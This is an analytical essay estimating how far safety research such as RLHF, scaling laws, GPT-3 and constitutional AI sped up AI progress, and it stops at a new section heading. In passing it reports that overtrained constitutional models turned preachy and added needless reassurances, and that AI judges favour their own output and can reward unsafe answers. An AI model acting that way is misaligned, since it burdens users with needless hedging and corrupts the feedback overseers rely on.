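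In 2023, private investment in AI as a whole fell slightly, but the part that went to generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, grew about eightfold to $25 billion. That increase is more than twice Habryka's $10 billion. But some of the money would otherwise have gone to other kinds of AI, and ChatGPT was not the only thing attracting investors. Image generators had drawn attention earlier in 2022, and GPT-4 followed in March 2023. This shift toward generative AI fits Habryka's belief that the new money was unusually well aimed at general systems, but it fits less well with the idea that ChatGPT quickly added $10 billion to total AI investment.

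Habryka also expected a good part of the increase to appear inside Google. Alphabet, its parent company, spent $31.5 billion on buildings and equipment in 2022 and $32.3 billion in 2023, so any immediate reaction must have mainly involved moving existing staff and computers to new work. Spending rose to $52.5 billion in 2024. Data centres take time to plan, so ChatGPT could have triggered some of that spending, but by then Google had also seen GPT-4 and a year of competing products.

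Both men were writing before the boom reached its full size. In *What just happened?*, Ngo cites a figure that AI investment made up 39% of inflation-adjusted US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025. An event that brought all of this investment forward would matter far more than $10 billion in one year. Christiano had said during the argument that it would be more reasonable to count this way, by asking how many dollars of investment ChatGPT had moved forward and by how much time.

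### The technique and the release

Dan Hendrycks, who co-wrote *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, made a stronger claim in another discussion with Christiano. He wrote that the alignment team's work on InstructGPT had been instrumental in making ChatGPT arrive "far earlier than it would have otherwise", though he did not say how much earlier. In his view, this had made Google more competitive and sent many billions of dollars into efforts to build general AI.

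Christiano blamed the way OpenAI released ChatGPT, free to anyone at the company's expense. Anthropic had built a very similar assistant much earlier and used it for research without attracting attention. He argued that critics should therefore object to laboratories that generate hype, not to safety research that makes products more viable.

Anthropic's example shows that RLHF could not have started a boom by itself, but not that the boom could have started without RLHF. If ChatGPT needed both a free release and human feedback to succeed, removing either would have prevented the whole effect, and Hendrycks and Christiano could both be right about their own part of the explanation.

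The 15 weeks between ChatGPT and GPT-4 help limit estimates of how much ChatGPT's release sped up progress. If GPT-4 would have set off the same boom without ChatGPT, the replacement lag for the launch is 15 weeks, and by the basic formula a boom that doubled the speed of progress would have gained seven and a half weeks. Christiano's upper figure of 4 weeks would be right if about 27% of later progress depended on the boom. Habryka's 16 weeks is more than the whole lag, so it could be right only if GPT-4 would not have been an adequate replacement or if an early start compounds.

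This limit applies to the launch but not to RLHF, because OpenAI also used RLHF on GPT-4. For RLHF, the lag is the time OpenAI or a rival would have needed to make a good enough chatbot without it. Schulman's description of repeated rounds of editing and training suggests months. If it had taken three months, and a quarter of later progress depended on the boom, RLHF's contribution through ChatGPT would have been about three weeks. If ordinary supervised training on dialogues would have been enough, as Christiano believes, the contribution would have been close to zero. It would have been several months only if companies had kept failing to build a popular chatbot for most of a year or longer, even with GPT-4 already trained and davinci-002 already on sale.

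## Scaling laws and GPT-3

ChatGPT needed a strong base model as well as human feedback. Its base, GPT-3.5, came from the same line as GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in May 2020 with ten times as many parameters as any comparable earlier model. Dario Amodei led the GPT-3 research, and several of the people who worked on it later founded Anthropic with him. Shortly before GPT-3, some of them had worked out formulas predicting that a much larger model would perform better. Christiano considers work like GPT-3 easier to criticise than RLHF.

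### What the formulas predict

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They measured each model's loss, a number that is low when the model gives a high probability to the token that actually comes next. The loss fell smoothly as the models, the data and the compute grew:

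**L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ ÷ N)^0.076**

**L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³ ÷ D)^0.095**

**L(C) = (3.1 × 10⁸ ÷ C)^0.050**

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of tokens and *C* is the training compute in petaflop/s-days (a million billion operations a second for a day). Each formula holds only if nothing else limits the model, so the one for *N* assumes plenty of data and long training.

The exponents are small, so lowering the loss takes large increases in scale. Doubling the parameters lowers the loss by 5%, and ten times the compute lowers it by 11%. Halving the loss would take about a million times the compute. A laboratory could use results from models no larger than GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters, to predict that a model with 175 billion would have a loss about 30% lower than GPT-2's, given enough data. The formulas could not predict what the larger model would be able to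 do. Kaplan and colleagues warned that smooth progress in the loss might hide sudden changes in ability.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" also found that a model's shape has little effect on its loss. Changing the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss by only a few percent. A laboratory could therefore put less effort into clever designs and more into making models larger.

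The most practical result was a rule for dividing compute between model size and training data. Training compute (*C*) is roughly 6 × model size (*N*) × amount of data (*D*), so with fixed compute, a larger model must train on less text. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the best model size grows as *C*^0.73 and the best amount of data as *C*^0.27, so a laboratory with ten times the compute should train a model 5.4 times larger on only 1.9 times as much text. Researchers at the time usually trained a smaller model until it had almost stopped improving. By the paper's calculation, a model 2.7 times larger could reach the same loss with 65% less compute if training stopped early, a compute-equivalent gain of about 2.9.

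### Earlier versions

Researchers at Baidu, the Chinese search company, had published similar curves more than two years earlier. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) used about 50 years' worth of processor time to study translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. In all four fields, error fell as a power of the amount of training data. For language models the exponent was between 0.06 and 0.09, close to OpenAI's later figure of 0.095, though the models processed text in different units. Better model designs lowered the whole curve without making it steeper. The researchers had a commercial motive, to learn which investments would improve products most, and they suggested using the curves to decide how much data to collect and how much computing power to buy.

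The Baidu and OpenAI projects weren't wholly independent. Hestness and colleagues cite a 2016 speech recognition paper that had already found a power law in the amount of data. Its first author, Amodei, had worked at Baidu and later co-wrote OpenAI's paper. Both projects therefore grew out of an effort to build a better speech recogniser.

A university group came closer still. In September 2019, Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, published a single formula for model size and data together. In the notation used above, its core is:

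**L(N, D) = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β**

*E* is the error that would remain however large the model and the dataset became. The other two terms shrink as the model and the dataset grow. Rosenfeld and colleagues fitted the formula to small models trained on part of the data, then predicted the error of models with 16 times the parameters and eight times the data, typically to within 5%. But their largest language model had 41 million parameters, about 1/36 as many as OpenAI's. They wanted to spare researchers trial and error with large models, and they mention no concern about dangerous AI.

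Kaplan and colleagues say in a footnote that this paper appeared after they had completed their own work. If so, OpenAI had its formulas about four months before publishing them in January 2020, though this does not show whether the delay was deliberate.

By the method of four dates, the replacement lag for the basic finding was zero or less, because others had published it first. OpenAI added a formula for compute, a rule for allocating it, and tests on much larger models of the type that would soon be standard. Anyone with Rosenfeld's formula could have derived the rule with a little calculus. If *N* × *D* is fixed, the loss is lowest when model size grows as *C* to the power β ÷ (α + β).

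The work also didn't need a rare theoretical insight. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós et al., 2026) reports that no earlier theory could predict the exponents for any modern language model, and that its own theory covers only the case where data is the limit. Researchers otherwise had to train many models and measure the exponents. That took a lot of computing power, which several companies had.

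### The mistake in the 2020 advice

The rule for dividing compute between model size and training data turned out to be wrong. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud et al., 2022) estimated the best division in three ways, using more than 400 models trained at DeepMind. The three estimates of the exponent for model size were 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, compared with 0.73 under the earlier rule. An exponent of 0.50 means that a laboratory with ten times the compute should make the model only about 3.2 times larger and train it on about 3.2 times as much text.

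One cause was the way OpenAI had trained its models. Developers make smaller adjustments to a model as training goes on, which improves the loss. Kaplan and colleagues used the same long schedule of shrinking adjustments for every model and measured losses partway through, before the models had benefited from the small final adjustments. This made short training on less data look worse than it was, which contributed to the advice to expand the model faster than the data. Many of their models also had fewer than 100 million parameters, and the trend bends slightly at larger sizes.

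Kaplan and colleagues had noticed a warning sign. Their formulas would contradict each other at around a trillion parameters, because the amount of data they recommended grew too slowly to support the predicted improvement. They suggested that at this point a model might have learned everything reliable that text could teach it.

DeepMind tested the new rule by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took the same training compute as its earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exams in 57 subjects, while Gopher scored 60.0%. Chinchilla was also much cheaper to run because it was a quarter of the size.

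By the new estimates, GPT-3's compute would have been best used to train a model of about 50 billion parameters on about a trillion tokens. OpenAI used 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Its own formula implied an even larger model for that budget, with roughly 300 to 500 billion parameters. Other laboratories copied the pattern of training large models on relatively little data. Hoffmann and colleagues list three large models from 2021 and 2022 that were also trained on between 270 and 300 billion tokens, although the largest had 530 billion parameters.

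How much this set laboratories back depends on what they would have done without OpenAI's advice. Before 2020, some had made the opposite mistake and trained models that were too small for their compute budgets. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) point out in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3, that training RoBERTa-Large, a 2019 model with 355 million parameters, took about as much compute as training a version of GPT-3 with 3 billion. By Hoffmann's estimates, the best size for that budget was about 6 billion. The comparison is rough because RoBERTa learned to fill gaps in text instead of continuing it, but it suggests that the 2020 advice improved on some existing practice and then recommended models that were too large at larger budgets.

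The Baidu results would have led closer to the right answer. Hestness and colleagues found that the best model size grew roughly as the 0.7 power of the amount of data. Applied to a compute budget, that trend would have meant using ten times the compute to train a model about 2.6 times larger on about 3.9 times as much text. This stretches their result, because they weren't looking for the best use of a fixed budget. Still, a laboratory that had read only their paper might have built better models in 2021 than one that had read only OpenAI's.

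The best MMLU score among these models rose by 16.1 points in the 19 months between GPT-3 and Gopher. At that pace, Chinchilla's 7.6-point lead over Gopher equals about nine months of progress on this test. An estimate of how much the scaling laws accelerated AI should subtract something for two years of badly proportioned models, but not the full nine months, because other laboratories might have made different mistakes without the 2020 paper.

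*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the corrected rule of thumb as 20 tokens per parameter, but stresses that this is best only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. Developers now often train small models on far more text than the rule suggests, because small models are cheaper to run once customers are using them.

### Why OpenAI built larger models

In a conversation that Anthropic published, its founders gave two safety reasons for their scaling work at OpenAI. They wanted to use RLHF on language models, but "the models weren't smart enough to do RLHF on top of". They also recalled doing the work within the safety team that Amodei had started, because forecasting where AI was heading would help people take them, and safety, seriously.

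The founders were speaking years later, at a company that sells large models and describes itself as focused on safety, so they had reason to remember the work this way. But there is earlier evidence for the RLHF motive. In a 2019 interview for what became *Empire of AI*, Amodei told the journalist Karen Hao that he wanted a language model strong enough to "really have a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences". Geoffrey Irving gives a similar account in Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*, which *What just happened?* quotes. His team had struggled to get language models to follow instructions, and then decided, "let's just make the language models stronger."

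This motive explains building a model somewhat larger than GPT-2 better than it explains building GPT-3. Four months after GPT-3 appeared, Stiennon and colleagues showed that RLHF worked well on a 1.3-billion-parameter model, at least for summaries. A serious conversation about values might need a much stronger model, but nobody had shown that it needed 175 billion parameters.

To convince people that AI would soon be powerful, the team had to show that larger models reliably did better. That was also a strong argument for building larger models, so faster progress was a foreseeable result of successful forecasting. The scaling-law paper's introduction and discussion are about predicting performance and using compute efficiently, and the paper doesn't present the work as safety research.

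Other people at OpenAI had other reasons. The first GPT model was mainly the work of Alec Radford and Ilya Sutskever. In the GPT-3 paper's list of contributions, Brown and colleagues call Sutskever an early advocate of scaling up such models and credit Radford with first showing that a language model can pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. Kaplan and Sam McCandlish first predicted that a giant model would keep improving. The paper describes GPT-3 as a test of whether a larger model would learn better from such examples.

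According to Hao, Sutskever wanted to test his ideas about scaling, OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman wanted to raise the company's profile, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted to be as ambitious as possible. A planned $1 billion investment from Microsoft was also at stake. Bill Gates had doubts about the investment and wanted an AI that could answer questions about books. In April 2019 OpenAI staff showed him an improved GPT-2, which eased his doubts enough for the deal to go ahead.

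Hao also reports that Amodei wanted to extend OpenAI's lead. He argued that the company should scale up as fast as possible but not release the result immediately, which would leave time to make it safe. Microsoft was about to deliver a supercomputer with 10,000 of Nvidia's best chips, and he wanted to use all of them on one model. Some colleagues preferred to scale up more gradually. As Ngo understands it, Amodei was thinking partly of a lead over China. Staying ahead of less careful rivals can count as a safety motive, but a company with no interest in safety would have made the same decision.

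The safety researchers did not all agree about scaling. Mallaby says Christiano, Amodei and Irving favoured scaling aggressively. But Christiano told Ngo that he had not supported scaling up GPT-2, and Ngo believes Christiano opposed the strategy inside the company.

Without its safety researchers, OpenAI would still have been interested in scaling. Radford had the model, Sutskever believed in scaling, and Altman and Brockman had reasons to approve a large project. But OpenAI might not have had the formulas that gave it confidence the project would work, or Amodei's insistence on doing it in one jump.

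### GPT-3 and its rivals

Other companies were already building larger language models. The table lists the main ones before and after GPT-3, with sizes mostly from Brown and Hoffmann.

| Model | Date | Developer | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | OpenAI | 1.5 billion |
| Megatron-LM | September 2019 | Nvidia | 8 billion |
| T5 | October 2019 | Google | 11 billion |
| Turing-NLG | February 2020 | Microsoft | 17 billion |
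| GPT-3 | May 2020 | OpenAI | 175 billion |
| GShard | June 2020 | Google | 600 billion, few of them active at once |
| PanGu-α | April 2021 | Huawei, in China | 200 billion |
| HyperCLOVA | May 2021 | Naver, in South Korea | 204 billion |
| Jurassic-1 | August 2021 | AI21 Labs, in Israel | 178 billion |
| Gopher | December 2021 | DeepMind | 280 billion |
| LaMDA | January 2022 | Google | 137 billion |
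| Megatron-Turing NLG | January 2022 | Microsoft and Nvidia | 530 billion |

GShard appeared too soon after GPT-3 to be a response to it, so Google was willing to build a very large model without GPT-3's example. But GShard was a translation system rather than an equivalent of GPT-3, and it used only a small fraction of its parameters for each word, so it took far less compute to train than is usual for a model of its size.

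The models before GPT-3 allow a rough estimate of the replacement lag. The largest ordinary model grew about 11-fold in the year from GPT-2 to Turing-NLG. At that pace, someone would have reached 175 billion parameters around the end of January 2021, eight months after GPT-3. But GPT-2 was itself an OpenAI model, and the trend from Megatron-LM to Turing-NLG alone gives a date about a year after GPT-3. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites 4.1-fold yearly growth in training compute, which implies a longer lag. At that rate, a tenfold increase from Turing-NLG would take about 20 months, which puts the replacement 17 months after GPT-3.

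PanGu-α, the first model in the table to match GPT-3's size in the same way, appeared 11 months after GPT-3, but Huawei had GPT-3 to learn from. Without it, companies might have stopped increasing the size of their models, because the returns looked poor. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, Turing-NLG scored only 1.5 percentage points higher than Megatron-LM, despite being twice the size. Some researchers concluded in 2020 that expanding hardware and data by further orders of magnitude was not the way forward. GPT-3 then scored 86.4% on LAMBADA with examples in its prompt, compared with the previous record of 68.0%.

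The scaling laws gave OpenAI a reason to expect steady returns from a tenfold jump in scale when test results seemed to be flattening out. A company that relied only on the test results might have made several smaller jumps, or waited for someone else to go first.

### How DeepMind and others responded

DeepMind had seemed unlikely to embrace scaling. Its head, Demis Hassabis, thought language had limited value for building intelligence because it lacked a connection to the physical world. The few people there who took human-level AI seriously mostly expected it to come from agents acting in simulated environments. In 2019 Jan Leike told the safety team that human-level AI might be about six years away, based on ideas like those behind scaling. Ngo recalls that almost nobody else at the company except Shane Legg was sympathetic to this view.

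Irving arrived from OpenAI in October 2019, according to Hao. He soon circulated "Language Is Enough", a memo he had first written at OpenAI. In it, he argued that a model that learns from text doesn't need its own connection to the physical world, because text contains the knowledge of people who live in that world. In Mallaby's telling, Irving's arrival "tipped the balance". He knew OpenAI had unreleased models more than ten times the size of GPT-2. He couldn't say so openly, but he could tell his new colleagues they needed to do better.

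Work on Gopher began in 2020. Hao gives GPT-3 more of the credit, reporting that it convinced DeepMind to put more resources into language models. The memo and GPT-3 probably reinforced each other, since GPT-3 was evidence for the memo's argument. DeepMind's move into language models doesn't show what the company would have done without safety-motivated researchers, because it depended on a model whose development Amodei had led and on an argument that Irving had brought with him. Irving has since written that technical safety work in AI companies both improves safety and speeds up progress. He thought the arguments for doing it were often correct, but found them "uneasy to live in day to day".

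Hao describes interested researchers and reluctant executives at other companies. At Google, Jeff Dean, then head of research, urged his division to combine its computing power and train one giant model, but the company's leaders did not agree until ChatGPT alarmed them. Meta's leaders turned down a similar request, so researchers there gathered what computing power they could. Alibaba, Huawei and Baidu added large language models to their existing research without making them a priority.

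These companies were more active than that account may suggest. Besides LaMDA, Google built two sparse models (the type GShard belongs to) with more than a trillion parameters each, which Hoffmann and colleagues cite. Huawei trained a model slightly larger than GPT-3, and Microsoft and Nvidia trained one three times GPT-3's size. The companies waited until after ChatGPT to reorganise around language models and spend without much restraint.

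### Could it have happened elsewhere?

Hao concludes that the enormous models and the race to build them "could only ever have arisen from the one place". She points to OpenAI's billionaire backers, its ideology and Altman's talent for raising money. A Chinese AI researcher told her that no team in China would have received $1 billion for a technology without clearly explaining what it would be good for. Ngo replies in a footnote that Hao isn't taking Moore's law seriously enough. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, which has made computing steadily cheaper.

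Moore's law makes a replacement likely eventually, but not soon. If computing costs halve every two years, a tenfold drop takes more than six and a half years. A company that was willing to spend what Turing-NLG cost in February 2020, but never more, would have reached GPT-3's size in about the autumn of 2026. Ngo's reply therefore works only if companies also increase their budgets.

Budgets were rising before GPT-3. Nvidia, Google and Microsoft each built a model larger than GPT-2 within a year of its release, and none of them needed OpenAI's fundraising. This is strong evidence against the idea that only OpenAI would have built large language models. Hao's claim is stronger if it is about how fast and expensive the race became. Almost every model of GPT-3's size came after GPT-3, several were trained on nearly the same amount of text, and the largest budgets came only after ChatGPT.

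Her claim is also about OpenAI as a whole, whose effect critics estimate at up to several years. The effect of its safety researchers is a narrower question, because Sutskever and Radford would still have been at OpenAI without them. OpenAI might then have built a model of perhaps 20 or 50 billion parameters in 2020 and a larger one in 2021. A lag of 8 to 17 months seems reasonable if the safety researchers at both OpenAI and DeepMind had been missing, and the lower end seems more likely if only Amodei's team had been. If a quarter of progress during that time depended on the jump to GPT-3, the gain would be two to four months. That fraction is a guess, and the estimate of about three weeks for RLHF's contribution through ChatGPT uses the same one.

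The gain could have shrunk later. Christiano has argued that holding back scaling leads to faster scaling afterwards, from a lower level of spending, and that it is better for the first transformative AI to cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion. GPT-3 fits this argument fairly well, because it used up affordable computing power that others had left idle. A laboratory starting a year later could have made the same jump at once, and might have avoided the mistake about data. But GPT-3 gave OpenAI a product to sell, a base for InstructGPT and a way to attract investment, and a later start would have delayed all three.

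On these figures, Christiano seems right to rank scaling above RLHF. The ranking is convenient for him, since RLHF was his own project and he says he did not support scaling up GPT-2, but the evidence for it doesn't depend on his account. University researchers had the core of RLHF for text in the same month as OpenAI, while GPT-3 had no ordinary rival of its size for about 11 months.

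## Constitutional training and AI feedback

Jared Kaplan, first author of OpenAI's scaling-law paper, later developed the main ideas of constitutional training at Anthropic. The method addresses a practical weakness of RLHF, which takes tens of thousands of human judgements and needs new ones whenever a company changes how it wants its model to behave. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath et al., 2022), published in December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release, described using an AI to make the judgements about harm by following a short list of written principles.

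They had safety reasons for doing this. People will need AI's help to supervise systems that know more than they do, and a page of principles is easier to inspect than a large set of labels. But the researchers also had two aims that any company selling a chatbot would share: to change a model's goals without collecting new labels, and to build an assistant that explained its refusals instead of dodging questions.

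### The two stages

The first stage begins with a model that RLHF has made helpful but not harmless. If a user asks how to break into a neighbour's wifi, the model may recommend an app. The developers then instruct it to point out what is harmful in its answer and to rewrite the answer. Each round of criticism and revision uses a principle drawn at random from a list of 16. Bai and colleagues ran four rounds on each of about 183,000 provocative prompts, three-quarters of them written by a model. They then fine-tuned a base model on the revised answers and on helpful answers to ordinary questions.

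In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each provocative prompt. Another model reads both, along with a principle such as choosing the answer that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely give. The probabilities it assigns to the two answers become the training label. A reward model learns from 183,000 of these AI judgements about harm and 135,000 human judgements about helpfulness, and the rest of the process is ordinary RLHF. Researchers call the general approach reinforcement learning from AI feedback.

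The models' critiques of their own answers were often inaccurate or overstated, and large models did about as well when they rewrote their answers without any critique.

Crowdworkers compared the resulting models about 18,000 times. They found the constitutional model less harmful than one trained on human judgements of both helpfulness and harm, and it lost little helpfulness. It almost never evaded a question. When the researchers trained it for too long, it became preachy and added stock reassurances to its replies.

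This comparison overstates the advantage of the AI labels. Anthropic had collected its human labels earlier, when crowdworkers simply picked the less harmful answer and so often rewarded evasion. It later told the crowdworkers testing the finished models to prefer a thoughtful refusal to an evasive one. The human-feedback model was therefore tested on a different goal from the one it was trained for. New human labels might have fixed this mismatch.

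In the 2022 experiment, the AI judged only harm and people still made every judgement of helpfulness, which matters more for capabilities. The experiment produced an assistant that was easier to sell, but it did not use AI labels to make the model better at answering questions.

### Cheap labels without a constitution

*Constitutional AI* combined writing down the principles a model should follow with having a model judge answers. The judging is the more likely route to wider capability, and it works without written principles. Bai and colleagues found that using more principles in the first stage did not noticeably improve harmlessness scores. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, used no constitution. They asked Google's PaLM 2 model which of two answers was better, and found that giving it detailed rating instructions changed its agreement with people by at most 1.3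 percentage points.

Unlike Bai's team, they compared human and AI labels directly. They trained otherwise similar models on each kind and had people rate the results.

| Measure | Human feedback | AI feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred to the supervised model, summaries | 73% | 71% |
| Preferred to the supervised model, helpful dialogue | 64% | 63% |
| Harmless answers to provocative prompts | 76% | 88% |
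| Reward model's agreement with people, summaries | 79.3% | 74.2% |
| Estimated cost of one comparison | $0.67 | $0.06 |

In head-to-head comparisons, raters liked the two kinds of model equally. Both wrote longer summaries than the supervised model. Correcting for length cut their win rates against it to about 60%, but the two rates stayed close.

The cost figures use 2023 prices for GPT-4 and Google's human annotation service, and exclude the cost of training annotators. At those prices, the harm comparisons in Anthropic's experiment would have cost about $122,000 with human annotators and $11,000 with a model. Saving about $110,000 would not have changed the plans of a company training some of the world's largest models.

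The time saved matters more, because a reward model's scores become less reliable as training changes the answers it judges. People can't label new answers fast enough, but an AI judge can score each one as it appears. When Lee and colleagues had a small model score summaries this way, raters preferred the results to the supervised model's summaries 74% of the time, compared with 68% when the team first trained a reward model on the same judge's labels. In the dialogue test, the model being trained started as an exact copy of its judge, and it still beat the original 66% of the time after training.

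AI feedback requires a model that judges well enough. The largest PaLM 2 model agreed with people about summaries 78% of the time, roughly as often as people agree with one another, but the smallest agreed only 63% of the time. When the order of the two summaries was swapped, the smallest model picked the same position more than half the time, and so picked a different summary. AI feedback therefore became practical only as language models improved, which limits how far ahead of everyone else its inventors could have been.

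These experiments also measured people's preferences rather than the models' capabilities. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal study of these methods, credits AI feedback with gains on some reasoning tasks and fewer invented facts. Lee and colleagues noticed some summaries in which only the human-feedback model had invented something, but the difference in accuracy across the 70 examples they checked was not significant.

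### From Claude to rubrics

Anthropic still uses written principles to train Claude. In January 2026 it published a new constitution, which replaces the list of separate principles with explanations of why Claude should behave in certain ways. The new constitution continues the part of the 2022 work that shapes behaviour. Training on written principles may make Claude a better product, but Anthropic could have built an assistant it could sell using human feedback, as its competitors did.

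The clearest case of a rival adopting the method is the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) names the constitutional approach and cites Bai's paper. DeepSeek used programs to check answers where it could, as in much of mathematics and coding. For other tasks, DeepSeek-V3 itself voted on the quality of answers, with written principles as additional input. The company reports that this significantly improved the model's results in subjective evaluations, and considers the combination of extra information and AI judgement to be of paramount importance. DeepSeek thus used AI feedback to improve answers in general, a task for which Anthropic's 2022 experiment had relied on people.

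In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) at Meta and New York University went further by having one model both write the answers and grade them. After three rounds of training on its own grades, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model had become a better grader, and it beat Claude 2 and an early GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of how well models follow instructions. The researchers wanted to overcome two limits they saw in RLHF, that human feedback is only as good as human ability and that the reward model doesn't improve while the language model trains. Their paper came 13 months after *Constitutional AI*, when AI feedback was already well known, so it is weak evidence that others discovered AI feedback independently. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reports that self-rewarding methods did poorly in mathematics, where an answer can read well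 and still be wrong.

#### Grading by checklist

Since 2025, much of the work on AI feedback has used rubrics, which are lists of specific things a good answer should contain. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, describe a version developed at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. An AI writes a separate rubric for each question, usually with a reference answer to work from. A second AI checks which criteria an answer meets:

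**reward = total weight of the criteria met ÷ total weight of all the criteria**

One question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with dangerously acidic blood. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer is only about 150 in the first four hours, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. The rubric has seven criteria, whose weights in the experiments add up to 5.3. An answer that recommended the full dose at once would miss the safe dose (1.0), the reason for a partial correction (0.7) and the warning about overcorrection (0.9). It could still earn 2.7 out of 5.3, about half marks, despite being unsafe by the rubric's own criteria. Gunjal and colleagues found fixed weights brittle, and got their best results by showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall score.

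A model with 7 billion parameters scored 23.9% on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a medical test, after training with a judge that simply rated answers from 1 to 10. Giving the judge a reference answer raised the score to 31.7%, and giving it a rubric based on the reference answer raised it to 35.9%. Nearly two-thirds of the improvement came from the reference answer rather than the rubric. Rubric training also has an advantage on HealthBench, because an AI judge marks the test using rubrics. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, rubric training improved on simple ratings by at most 7% in relative terms.

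AI-written rubrics also did as well as those written by physicians, which scored 34.8%. HealthBench needed 262 physicians to write 48,562 criteria, and Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) call the cost of such work prohibitive in their survey of the field, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*. The volume of grading is even larger. Gunjal's medical training set has about 20,000 questions, and the model wrote 16 answers to each. Checking every criterion separately would take some 2.4 million judgements for one pass through the questions, and human graders would have to make them while the model was training.

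It is unclear how much credit *Constitutional AI* deserves for rubrics. *EvoRS* (2026) traces criteria written for a single task directly back to the broad principles in *Constitutional AI*. Chen and colleagues count it among the early efforts, but describe separate lines of work in testing, reinforcement learning and safety that converged on the same design. The word "rubric" comes from education, where teachers had long marked essays against written criteria. Gunjal and colleagues do not cite *Constitutional AI*. They started from the automatic checks used in mathematics and programming, and from medical tests like HealthBench. They do cite a later paper with "constitutionally" in its title, so they had probably heard of the method. *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) cites Gunjal and colleagues, not *Constitutional AI*, for the idea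 of extending checkable rewards to open-ended tasks.

One of Gunjal's experiments suggests that the constitution contributed little. A fixed list of general criteria, such as being concise and correct, did worse than criteria written for each question, and a constitution is closer to the fixed list. The systems that developers built to collect cheap AI preferences are a more plausible contribution. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), these systems later made it possible to test models at scale and to train them with rubrics.

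### How soon others would have done it

Parts of the method already existed in 2022. Bai and colleagues describe three earlier projects as very similar to their first stage, including a 2021 test of whether language models could take ethical advice in plain language and a project from Jan Leike's team at OpenAI. They also found some resemblance between their principles and DeepMind's Sparrow, which divided harmlessness into separate areas.

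Replacing human labels with a model's predictions was not a new idea either. Christiano recalls that his group discussed it during the early RLHF work, as something to do once models could predict human judgements without special training. But his group was part of the safety community, so this doesn't show how soon anyone else would have tried it.

Work outside that community is better evidence. In October 2022, Google researchers posted a method for improving a language model's reasoning by training it on the answers it gave most consistently. Self-Instruct, a university-led project released in the same month as *Constitutional AI*, had GPT-3 write new instructions and answers and then trained it on them. Both replaced human work with a model's output, though neither used an AI to choose between two answers. Lee and colleagues credit Bai's team with the first use of AI feedback in this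 form, and they also cite a 2022 paper on getting rewards from language models as related work.

GPT-4 followed in March 2023, and researchers were soon using it to grade other models in tests such as MT-Bench. Once an AI's grades are good enough for a test, using them as training rewards takes little extra work. It therefore seems reasonable to estimate that, without any safety researchers, training on AI feedback would have arrived three to nine months later. Lee's paper appeared nine months after Bai's, but it built on Bai's work, so that gap isn't an upper limit on the delay.

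In 2023, most progress still came from larger models, better data and human feedback. If we guess that 2% to 5% of that year's progress depended on AI labels, the basic formula gives a gain of between two days and two weeks.

### Tasks that are hard to check

The share could be much larger now. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning has advanced most where a reference answer or a test program can show whether an answer is right. No program can do this for a legal argument or a research plan. If AI judges could grade such work reliably, companies could apply the training behind reasoning models to many more kinds of work. In *What just happened?*, Ngo suggests that reliable grading may be the next big bottleneck in AI capabilities. He expects work on AI-assisted supervision to produce valuable training data for current models but to be too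 weak to oversee much more capable ones.

Researchers are still struggling with the problem. In *QUBRIC*, a project at Amazon and Georgia Tech, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that open-ended questions lead to vague rubrics. Narrowing the questions alone introduced invented references that no model could verify, so every answer failed and the model had nothing to learn from. Chen and colleagues add that poor rubrics can mislead training and that AI judges tend to favour their own output. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review that shares the textbook's title, treats the bias in AI labels as a central open question.

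These difficulties make grading a bottleneck for training on open-ended tasks, but not necessarily for AI progress overall. Models could keep improving through training on mathematics and programming, and some of that skill may carry over to work that is harder to grade. The published gains from rubrics are also modest so far, although results from a small model trained on medical questions are a poor guide to what a leading company could achieve with its best model as the judge.

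Even if AI grading proved decisive, *Constitutional AI* would account for little of its effect, because DeepSeek and Meta were both using AI feedback by 2024. Any large acceleration would have to come from newer work. If a safety team developed a reliable grader two months before anyone else, and a third of progress during that time depended on it, AI would arrive about three weeks sooner. Scale AI and Amazon are working on the same problem for commercial reasons, so even a two-month lead may be hard to get.

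## Step-by-step grading and interpretability

Outcome supervision grades only a model's final answer, so it can reward bad reasoning that reaches the right conclusion. Process supervision tries to prevent this by grading every step of the reasoning. Safety researchers promoted the method, and by 2023 it also looked like the best way to make models good at mathematics. Some safety researchers thought interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, would improve capabilities too, because anyone who understood how models worked would soon be able to build better ones.

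### The case for grading steps

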